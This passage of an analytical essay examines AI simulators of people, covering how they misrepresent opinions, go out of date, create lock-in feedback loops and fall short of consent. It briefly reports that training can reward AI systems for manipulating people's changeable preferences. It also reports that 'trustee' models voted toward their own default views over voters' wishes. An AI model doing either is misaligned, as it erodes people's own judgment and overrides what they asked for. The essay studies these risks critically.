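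The argument assumes that the simulator can faithfully imitate any person at any cognitive task, that it works much faster and more cheaply than the person, and that many copies can run at once. It also assumes that all the most capable AI systems are pure simulators of this kind. Biddulph accepts that these simulators might be less capable than AI could be, but thinks they would still transform society. Biddulph also warns that powerful simulators could be very harmful and destabilizing, even if much safer than the AI systems now expected, and wants society to discuss carefully how to use them.

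*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* makes a related argument, but requires an imitation so close that no combination of people and machines, even with an enormous computing budget, could tell it from the person by what each wrote or said over about a year. The paper argues that large organizations of such imitations could amount to an aligned superintelligence. The simulators researchers have tested are nowhere near that standard.

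Perfect imitation would also copy the person's faults. In a comment on *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a reader objects that people don't automatically share each other's goals, so a simulated person isn't aligned with anyone else either. The post itself gives the example of a simulated stock trader who, if the character is well chosen, would mostly resist insider trading but might give in under enough pressure from the company. A thousand fast copies of one person would also have far more power than that person ever had, and the person's past behavior is poor evidence of how the copies would use it.

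An emulation may not stay aligned with the original person either. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation would have to keep studying its original just to maintain a perfect understanding of her goals, and suggests that alignment would usually break down eventually. In favor of simulation, the post also argues that it may be very difficult to build an AI system that is smarter than a person and aligned with her unless the system contains a detailed model of her, whether or not its developers intended one.

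The assumption that every leading system is a pure simulator matters most for oversight. If it held, people would have to supervise a great deal of fast work, but a person could have done each piece of it. If one lab used reinforcement learning to build a system with abilities that no person has, many simulators could review its work quickly, but they would be no better than the people they simulate at telling whether the work was right.

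## When a simulated answer misrepresents someone

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to schedule its operations, and a simulator answers for a nurse who is away. The nurse opposes the plan, fearing that the system will keep postponing patients who don't complain. The simulator can misrepresent the nurse in three ways. It can give the wrong answer and support the plan, which is the only one of the three errors that most accuracy tests detect. It can give the right answer for reasons the nurse doesn't hold, such as a fear of job losses. If the hospital then guaranteed everyone's job, the simulator would support the plan even though the nurse still opposed it. Or it can accurately predict the wrong thing, such as the nurse's first reaction when the hospital wanted to know what the nurse would think after reading about a trial of the system.

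### Wrong answers behind a tolerable total

Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's employees are absent, and 150 of them oppose the plan while 850 support it. Their simulators detect half of the opponents and wrongly mark 5% of the supporters as opposed. On average, the result is as follows.

| | Counted as opposed | Counted as in favor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really opposed | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Really in favor | 42.5 | 807.5 | 850 |
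| Total | 117.5 | 882.5 | 1,000 |

The hospital would report 11.8% opposition when the true figure is 15%. Many surveys have errors of that size, and 88% of the individual answers are right. But half of the real opponents, 75 people, are counted as supporters, and an opponent is ten times as likely as a supporter to be misclassified. If the hospital invited everyone counted as an opponent to discuss their objections, it would leave out those 75 people, and 36% of the people it invited would not oppose the plan.

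A more accurate total can come with more mistakes about individuals. If the simulators wrongly marked 75 supporters as opposed, instead of 42 or 43, the total would be exactly right, but the number of misrepresented people would rise from about 118 to 150.

Tests of whether a model can replace human raters may also favor the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines one such test using simulated pools of ten raters, each split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group often passed, even when it was somewhat less consistent than the people, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. A model that mixed both views in proportion passed about as often as one that ignored the minority, so passing doesn't show that a model represents the minority's views.

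### Flattened groups

The opponents whom simulators miss likely include people whose views are unusual for their group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four language models told to speak as a member of one of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. The open-ended questions included what life is like for the group in the United States and what the person thinks about immigration.

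Wang and colleagues found two problems. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote. When a model was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer opened with regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The researchers think this happens because online text seldom identifies its author's group, so much of the text a model is trained on about blind people was written by others. The models' answers were also less varied than those of real group members. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Its answers about being non-binary often described people ignoring one's pronouns, while real participants described more varied experiences, and one used both "he" and "they".

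Using a typical name instead of a group label often brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote. Adding randomness to GPT-4's output made it incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. The models showed no clear tendency to sound like people outside the group when judging whether a message was toxic, a typical rating task in AI training.

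Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. Assistant training, which narrows the range of a model's answers, is a more likely cause, and all four models had gone through some version of it. If this narrowing is the main cause, simulators built on base models should flatten groups less.

The models in that study date from 2023, but newer ones still make members of a group too alike. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used GPT-6 Sol to answer a national survey's questionnaire as 640 invented Koreans. Two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same way. When real demographic groups differed, the personas reversed the direction of the difference about as often as they reproduced it.

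Giving a model a record of the actual person reduces misrepresentation but doesn't eliminate it. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) simulated Twin-2K-500 participants' answers to a questionnaire on distrust of the health care system. The simulated answers clustered more than those of an earlier human sample, with few at the extremes. A patient who deeply distrusts hospitals could therefore seem only mildly skeptical. Simulations are also less accurate for some groups than for others.

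A model's summary can underrepresent minority answers even when the answers themselves are correct. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model's summaries represented people less well if they considered themselves in the minority.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A person's reasons matter when a decision can still change, because they determine which compromise the person would accept. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested whether a model could predict people's reasons for wanting or rejecting a product. They asked 94 Indian women to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and to explain why. The researchers sorted the explanations into seven possible reasons, such as price and trust in the evidence,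 and recorded whether each counted for or against buying.

These reasons helped predict the women's ratings. A statistical model that used only a woman's background and the product was off by 0.86 points on average. Adding her reasons reduced the average error to 0.63 points. The researchers then had a language model guess the reasons in 30 difficult cases, without seeing the woman's explanation or rating.

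| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error in the rating |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Taken at random from other cases | 1.85 |
| Guessed by a language model | 2.28 |

The guessed reasons were worse than no reasons. The language model tended to repeat the product's selling points even when a participant had rejected them. One participant doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulator might count the natural ingredients as a reason to buy because the advertisement did. If simulators judged an AI system from its developer's description, they might similarly repeat its selling points.

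The test is small, and the women explained their ratings after giving them, so they may partly have been justifying them. The language model also had far less information about them than a long interview would have provided. Pandey and Jajoo measured reasons separately from answers, so their results don't show how often a simulator gives the right answer for the wrong reasons.

Asking a simulator to explain its answers doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a reason before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. Because the request influenced the choices, the stated reasons can't be treated as a neutral record of how the models choose when they aren't asked for a reason.

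People don't fully know their own reasons either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. It would therefore be unfair to require a simulator to identify the true cause of the nurse's opinion. It is more reasonable to require reasons the nurse would stand by, since the hospital will respond to those.

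### Misrepresentation that people don't notice

People can help safeguard against misrepresentation by correcting their own simulators, but they may overlook errors. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the United Kingdom help build agents to represent them on questions about household energy. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios, and revised the description where the two differed too much. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

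The people and their agents then separately answered questions about new scenarios. Some agents took the same side as their person throughout, while others almost never did. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did. One question was whether to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favor and the person was against. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents emphasized the benefits to the grid. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents had no specific information about people's views on them.

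The participants hadn't seen these comparisons when they judged their agents. Each knew only their own agent, so nobody could notice a bias the agents shared. Fell argues that taking part in the design can itself create too much trust. Some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which makes it hard to say whether the agent had learned their view or shaped it. With 12 people and mostly unfamiliar topics, the study can't show how common these problems are.

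### Delegates and trustees

A simulator that perfectly predicts a person's immediate answer can still be a poor guide to what they would think after learning more. Deliberative polls measure the difference by asking people the same questions before and after they study and discuss an issue. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzed three large deliberative polls and found that participants' positions changed relative to one another instead of all moving the same way. A developer therefore couldn't estimate considered views by adding the same shift to everyone's first answer.

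Political theorists have long disputed whether a representative should act as a delegate or a trustee. A delegate does what constituents say they want, while a trustee does what he or she judges best for them, even if they would vote otherwise. Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, defended trustees in 1774: "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and chose 15 policies. Experts largely agree on five of these, such as vaccination requirements for schoolchildren, while the other ten are contested, such as raising the minimum wage. As delegates, four models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how good a yes or a no would be for the voter in each of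 six five-year periods. The researchers combined the estimates for each option:

total benefit = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the benefit in the first five years and u₅ the benefit in the last five. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α gives the future more weight. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose a voter's estimated benefits from a yes are 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and those from a no are 60, 55, 50, 45, 45 and 45. With α at 1, yes wins by 360 to 300. With α at 0.3, no wins by 83 to 63. (The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term estimate.)

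They then compared the votes with each model's default, which is how it voted without information about any voter. The table shows the average agreement on contested policies when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

| Model | Delegate's agreement with the default | Trustee's agreement with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
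| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, support for more immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. The change was greatest for voters whose views were furthest from the models' default positions. On contested policies, agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats.

When acting as trustees, three of the four models moved closer to the experts on policies with an expert consensus. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can promote people's welfare on well-understood questions but risk paternalism and bias on others. The evidence for the benefit is weak because the experts' position was also every model's default on all five policies. The trustees may have weighed the voters' interests well, or just followed the models' default opinions, as they apparently did on contested policies. A better test would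 include policies on which a model's default differs from the experts' view. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether they endorsed the trustees' decisions.

For now, a delegate is the safer design because its errors are easier to find: researchers can compare its prediction with the person's own answer. If a developer wants a trustee, the people it represents should know that it may vote against their stated wishes.

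### Simulated discussion

Developers could instead try to reach considered views by having simulators of different people discuss an issue. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tried to reproduce a South Korean poll about resuming construction of two nuclear reactors. The real panel's support for resuming barely changed during its three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2%. The simulated groups moved by up to 18 points, and with all six models they ended with a majority for halting construction. The results were similar when the agents couldn't see one another's arguments, so much of the change didn't come from discussion. The agents had only five facts about each real respondent, such as age and party, so this is a weak test of detailed simulators.

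In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that simulated deliberation lacks the real differences of perspective that make human deliberation valuable. Flechtner ran 1,980 sessions with groups of five AI agents on 12 subjects that real citizens' assemblies had debated. Two-thirds of the sessions included a discussion. Agents rated statements about the subject and ranked possible policies at the start and end of each session.

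One of the measures checks whether people's disagreements about policy match their disagreements about the underlying considerations. For each pair of members, it takes the correlation between their ratings of the statements and the correlation between their policy rankings. Then

consistency = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

If two members' ratings correlate at −0.5 and their rankings at −0.4, the gap is 0.1 and their consistency score is 0.8, even though they tend to disagree. A pair with correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 gets the same score. A group can therefore improve its score without reaching agreement.

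| Measure | People | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Distance between members' answers at the start | 18.8 | about 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Gain in consistency, with detailed instructions | 0.099 | 0.029 |

The AI groups' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as the human ones, but the agents started out only about a third as far apart as the human participants. The humans then moved closer together, while the agents moved slightly further apart. The small gain in consistency came mostly from practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and consistency fell on some ethical questions.

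These agents all had the same instructions and no information about any person, so it isn't surprising that they were alike. The result doesn't show that simulators of five real people would be alike. In a smaller trial of 60 discussions, which came closer to that case, Flechtner sorted real participants into five clusters by their opinions and gave each agent the outlook of one cluster. These agents started further apart than people, at 27.7, but their consistency did not improve. They came to agree more on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas people had moved closer on both, especially on policies.

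The greater initial distance is partly a product of the design. On one subject, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each cluster got one agent, so a single participant's outlook had as much representation as that of 14 people. Also, none of the agents represented an identifiable person with a detailed record. Still, Flechtner has good reason to doubt tools presented as speaking for perspectives missing from a discussion. A representative has to respond to new arguments as the absent person would, and a polite, well-reasoned contribution is no evidence that it does. Flechtner accepts AI as an aid that suggests considerations people may have missed, as long as people weigh those considerations themselves.

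### What would otherwise speak for them

People may be represented no better without a simulator. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate politicians*, asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate public support for various policies. The politicians made large errors, often misjudged what the majority wanted, and were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens. They were no better at judging their own party's voters.

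The way researchers ask may make politicians seem worse at judging their constituents' views than they are. *Beyond the mean* (Dias, Lucas and Sheffer, 2026) studied nearly 800 local politicians in Canada, most of whom overestimated how conservative their constituents were. This bias fell by half when the politicians drew the whole range of their constituents' views instead of placing the average constituent on a scale.

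Elections also give only a rough idea of what people want, because a vote for a candidate covers a whole program. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of proposals from the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Fine-tuned language models predicted these choices better than assuming that people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their side of politics. But anyone who can manipulate the inputs to such systems may be able to change the views the systems report.

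Surveys also have faults. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recounts the criticism that poll results mix informed and uninformed opinions and depend on how the pollster frames the question. It adds that even a deliberative poll measures a hypothetical opinion, the one the public would hold if it were better informed.

The hospital should therefore compare its simulators with the alternatives, such as assuming that all 1,000 absent employees agree or asking a random sample of 100 of them.

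| Method | Reported opposition | People counted on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everyone agrees | 0% | 150 |
| Use the simulators | 11.8% | about 118 |
| Ask 100 people at random | 15%, give or take 3 or 4 points | None, but 900 give no answer |

If everyone who is selected replies, the poll's total is about as accurate as the simulators' total. The hospital can improve the poll by asking more people, whereas adding simulators wouldn't remove their bias. With a poll, the hospital also doesn't attribute opinions to the 900 people it leaves out.

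If the employees can't be reached, using the simulators is slightly better than assuming agreement. But if the simulators wrongly marked more than 8.8% of supporters as opposed, they would misclassify more people than assuming agreement would. Even at 5%, the hospital would do better to report the total as an estimate without naming individuals.

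## Changing minds and the risk of lock-in

The nurse who opposes the hospital's scheduling system may come to like it after working with it for a year. A simulator built from last year's interview would still predict opposition, and a hospital that kept consulting it would keep counting the nurse as an opponent. Lock-in happens when earlier values or views persist because systems keep acting on them after people would have changed their minds. It can affect one person, as here, or a whole population, if simulators shape what AI systems tell people, people's opinions shift in response, and developers build the next simulators from those opinions.

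### Answers that go out of date

Suppose a simulator matches every answer a person gave on the day of the interview. Each year the person changes 5% of the answers that are still the same, and never changes one back. Then

agreement after t years = 0.95^t

If 5% of a person's original answers change each year and never change back, the simulator's agreement with their current answers falls to 77% after five years and 60% after ten, even though it reproduces the interview as well as before. The decline is slightly slower if answers can change back. For example, if each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 5% chance of flipping each year, agreement after five years is 80%. The decline is much slower if all the changes occur in a volatile tenth of the questions. If half of the remaining original answers to those questions change each year, agreement levels off at about 90%.

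In a vote, outdated answers can do more harm than random errors because they are often wrong in the same direction. Suppose 600 of a group's 1,000 members favor a rule and 400 oppose it. Some years later, 150 of the supporters have changed their minds, so 550 members now oppose it. If half of each original group, including 75 of the members who changed their minds, vote through simulators from the time of the first vote, the rule survives by 525 to 475.

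People's views do move together. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,034 American adults the same five questions about the economy in September, October and November 2026. Over those eight weeks, Democrats' confidence rose by 11 points relative to Republicans' on a standard index. Counting changed answers would not have revealed this shift, because the share of participants who repeated their answer from four weeks earlier (68% to 85%, depending on the question) was about the same in the quiet first month as in the second, when Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and share prices fell.

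Moral judgments can shift within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's choices. For the least consistent people, the models' errors mostly grew with the number of questions between the training data and the prediction. Noise alone could explain frequent errors but not growing ones, so some of these people had probably started to decide differently.

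Longer periods are harder to study. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their answers in 2023. GPT-5.4 picked the exact answer 53% of the time, compared with 48% when it knew nothing about the person, and did worst for people with unusual patterns of answers. But the later questions differed from the earlier ones, so the study can't show how much of the error came from people changing. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) had models imitate one volunteer using ten years of the volunteer's private messages, and the models' success depended on which period of messages they used.

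### Predicting a response to new circumstances

A good enough simulator might not need new answers. If it captured why the nurse opposed the scheduling system, it could predict what the nurse would think of the system once it had a rule protecting patients who don't complain.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 54 people on three subjects: health care, surveillance cameras and housing density. Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then repeated the ratings under hypothetical conditions, for example if camera operators kept footage for only two days. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning. From this material, models had to infer 356 current beliefs and predict 1,386 ratings under the new conditions.

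| Prediction | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Share of reachable gap closed by the best model | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable. A prediction of a current belief had to match exactly, but a predicted rating in a new situation counted as correct if it was within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale, so even random guesses scored 43%. The share of the gap closed is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the models were much worse at new situations. It is a rough figure because the human scores come from only 13 people who retook the test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

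Personal information helped, but mainly when it was on the same subject. GPT-4o scored 40% on new situations when given only a person's demographics and 63% when given their own interview and survey answers. It scored 39% with someone else's interview and 45% with the right person's interview on a different subject. What someone had said about cameras was little help in predicting how new facts would affect their view of housing.

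Giving a model more of an interview did not reliably improve its accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave a model the whole interview instead of five questions and answers, its accuracy on current beliefs rose by about five points, though the sample was too small to confirm the gain. Its accuracy on new situations changed by no more than one point. Many participants gave their decisive reasons early and later only elaborated on them. Removing or moving the decisive answers lowered accuracy more than replacing later, less informative answers with unrelated text.

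The models struggled most to predict whether a person would change their mind at all. On health care, GPT-4o predicted this correctly only 49% of the time, although it got the direction of change right in 89% of cases. It tended to predict no change, which is especially harmful in a simulator meant to represent someone over several years.

Other experiments found different biases. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models of individual participants changed their views more often than the participants did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed when they weren't given the person's starting belief. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that digital twins of 341 people, built only from demographic and personality data, shifted toward others' opinions more easily than the people did. Those twins reacted to other people's views,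 whereas HugAgent used interviews and changed the facts of the policy. The direction of the error seems to depend on the setup, so developers can't correct it by making every simulator change its views more easily.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) give a general reason for caution in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. A barometer reading can predict the weather without causing it. Likewise, a simulator may have learned which answers go together without learning what would change them. Its past accuracy is then weak evidence that it will be accurate under conditions nobody has faced. As Huxiu points out, HugAgent tests only reactions to hypothetical conditions, not how views develop over years of real life.

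Developers could instead keep simulators up to date with the news. Lin and colleagues tried this by combining people's September answers and household information with later news. The predicted changes in the gaps between groups correlated with the real changes at 0.93, or at 0.77 when comparisons between parties were excluded. For individuals, the correlation was only 0.09 after accounting for each person's starting point. A statistical model trained on the actual changes reached 0.17 when it also had traits such as optimism, but adding those traits to the simulator's prompt lowered the simulator's correlation to 0.04. News can therefore improve an estimate for a group while revealing very little about which members have changed their answers. Zhang and Ma found that telling models the date and current events hardly affected how well they predicted people's answers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

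The underlying language model goes out of date too. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, call this "value lock-in". They point out that a model trained on data from before 2018 would not predict the shift in social media users' privacy concerns after March 2018. They regard this as a practical obstacle that later models might overcome. A newer model solves only part of the problem for a simulator of one person, because it has information about world events but not about how that person reacted to them.

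### When opinions feed back into the data

Collective lock-in can happen even if every record is current. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with an air of authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes their own observations and also hears the AI system's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice.

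Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI system gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each trip from the people to the AI system and back multiplies the double-counted confidence by

echo factor = n × a × b

If the factor is below 1, the echoes fade and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will not settle on the truth. Suppose there are 100 people, a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. The factor is 2, so ten round trips multiply an early error's weight about a thousandfold. (In practice, people may give less weight to any one opinion as the group grows, which would lower the factor.)

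The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns from sources other than people. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, and a question about values may not have one. For one person and their own simulator, n is 1, and the loop grows only if at least one of them trusts the other more than itself. This is plausible because a simulator is meant to follow its person, and some participants in Fell's study of household energy preferred their agent's answer to their own.

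Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority. The authority, another copy of the model, only summarized what the group believed. On all four subjects, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. The simulation also exaggerates the effect if language models are more easily swayed than people.

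Their real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI models through a third-party website over a year. The researchers measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three switches to a newer version of a model, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six tests pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

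A sudden break on the date of a switch is harder to explain by gradual trends, but Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused it and call for randomized trials. Their data also cover the topics people wrote about rather than their beliefs, and users could discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing about them as much as before. The study gives a reason to investigate the loop further, but it is far from showing that lock-in has occurred.

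*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that students adjusted how much they relied on an assistant's advice when they got feedback, but not through repeated exposure alone. People seldom get feedback about who was right on questions of value, so misplaced trust could last. Training may also encourage AI systems to exploit that trust. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that existing training methods can reward AI systems for influencing people in questionable ways when those people's preferences can change.

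A prediction can also come true because someone acts on it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told 201 people that an AI system had predicted which of two options they would choose, and let the prediction determine how much the options paid. Each person actually got the same prediction in all five rounds, yet its accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people adapted their choices. Similarly, a hospital might stop offering the nurse any work with AI systems because a simulator predicts opposition. The nurse would then have no chance to come to like these systems, and a later check would seem to confirm the prediction.

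Developers could weaken the loop by tracking where opinions come from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to discount reports that add no new evidence. This reduced drift and related errors by 65% to 91% on average, but both the loop and the people who passed on the reports were simulated. With real people, developers would have to find out which of a person's opinions began with a chatbot, and the person may not know. Keeping real people involved also seems to help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which groups made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while groups of people and AI systems balanced creativity and diversity better.

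### Refreshing, expiry and asking again

The obvious remedy for outdated records is to re-interview people and stop using any record after a set date. How long a record should last depends on how fast the answers change. The table assumes a perfect simulator and answers that never change back.

| Answers that change each year | Agreement after five years | Time until agreement falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
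| 1% | 95% | 10 years |
| 5% | 77% | 2 years |
| 20% | 33% | 6 months |

A single expiry date for a whole simulator would therefore be too late for some topics and needlessly early for others. Someone's account of their childhood could stay in use for a decade, while their opinion of a new technology might need replacing within months.

Many people won't come back to be interviewed. Of the 1,999 people who completed Lin and colleagues' first survey, only 1,036 took part in the third, eight weeks later. If simulators expired without a new interview, the people who didn't return would drop out of the results, and those who remained might have different views. A less drastic approach is to reduce a simulator's confidence as its record ages. Suppose a simulator predicts a 90% chance that someone would answer yes on the day of the interview. If yes and no answers each change at a rate of 5% a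 year, and none change back, the predicted chance of a yes should fall to about 72% after five years.

This adjustment matters if the developer plans to ask people again when the simulator's confidence falls, as in active learning. An old interview can't show that the person has since changed their mind, so without the adjustment the simulator would stay as confident as before. Confidence can be misleading even when the record is new. In HugAgent, longer interviews made a model more confident in its wrong predictions about health care and surveillance.

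Developers should therefore also ask a random sample of people, including those whose simulators give high-confidence predictions. They would have to allow for ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. If 80% of people repeat an answer after two weeks and 72% do so after two years, only the eight-point difference is evidence of lasting change. Developers should also get people's answers before showing them the predictions, since the predictions could influence what they say.

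Old laws and surveys also preserve past views, as defenders of simulators can fairly point out. A constitution may bind people born long after it was written, and politicians cite polls that are years old. But a poll carries a date and covers only the questions the pollster asked, whereas an old simulator can produce an answer to today's question that looks new. Citizens can also repeal a law. If outdated simulators help decide on the repeal, as in the vote of 525 to 475, they help keep the law in force against the people who now oppose it. Agnew and colleagues make a related objection, which better models would not remove, that people lose their chance to withhold data, express discontent or resist when models replace them.

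### Which changes should count

Refreshing a simulator makes sense only if a person's latest answer matters most, and Keswani and colleagues doubt that it always does. Many of their participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier, more careful choices are the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers want to collect people's reasons as well.

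A developer could show people their old and new answers and ask which they stand by. This would catch changes caused by slips or tiredness, but it wouldn't be enough when an AI system caused the change, because the same influence could make people endorse the new answer. Comparing users of the system with similar people who don't use it could show how much it had changed opinions, though not whether the new opinions were worse. In doubtful cases the person's current view should prevail, because a developer who could dismiss changes of mind as illegitimate would be tempted to dismiss the inconvenient ones.

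People sometimes want an earlier view to prevail over a later one. A patient with bipolar disorder may ask a hospital in advance to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse. The hospital has good reason to honor this request, because the patient foresaw a particular change, had grounds to distrust it and limited the request to that situation. An ordinary interview for a simulator contains no such request. When the nurse tells an interviewer that the scheduling system is a bad idea, the nurse is reporting an opinion, not promising to keep it.

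## Why predicting a choice is not obtaining consent

The bipolar patient's request gives the hospital a permission that it would otherwise lack. A correct prediction that the patient would have made such a request gives it none. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Consent is an act by which a person changes what others may do.
2. A prediction of someone's choice, however accurate, is not an act of that person.
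3. A simulator can therefore provide evidence of what someone wants, but it cannot give permission for them.

Few people would dispute the second step, but the first is harder to defend because people often act as if it matters what someone would have agreed to.

### What someone would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is the philosophical term for an agreement that someone would have given but didn't. John Rawls gave it a central place in political philosophy by asking which principles of justice people would accept if they did not know their own position in society. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people aren't bound by an agreement they never made. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, paraphrases the objection as saying that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all", rather than a weaker form of it. Similarly, an athlete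 doesn't get a medal for a race they would have won under other conditions. According to Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, social contract theorists have since used hypothetical agreement mostly to justify principles, and have avoided the question of how it could bind anyone.

Another objection is that hypothetical consent provides no justification of its own. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive. She would agree to it because she wants to live, and her wish to live seems reason enough to treat her, whatever she would have said.

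Enoch answers with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion (in the example) forbids transfusions. A transfusion would benefit both patients equally, but the second would refuse it, and that surely makes some moral difference. The doctor also doesn't need to know whether the first patient would agree out of fear of death or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. So what a patient would have chosen can matter in its own right.

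Enoch separates two concerns about autonomy to explain when hypothetical consent matters. Nonalienation means that a person's life fits their own deep commitments, and sovereignty means that they have the final say on certain matters. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the salt on his dinner is his decision, and she overrides it. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, since a doctor who withholds blood from the Christian Scientist respects her commitments, but it cannot serve sovereignty, because the patient has not decided anything. Enoch's clearest case is sex, where sovereignty matters so much that no prediction of consent could replace actual consent.

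On this view, a simulator could help a doctor avoid a treatment that went against everything the patient believed in, but the decision would still be the doctor's.

Enoch also describes a Christian Scientist who is deeply committed but weak-willed. If he were awake and facing death, he would give in and ask for blood. A simulator that predicted his choice would therefore accept the transfusion, while one that modeled his commitments would refuse it. Enoch is unsure what the doctor should do. Accuracy tests favor the first simulator because they compare predictions with people's actual answers.

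### A simulator that is right 99% of the time

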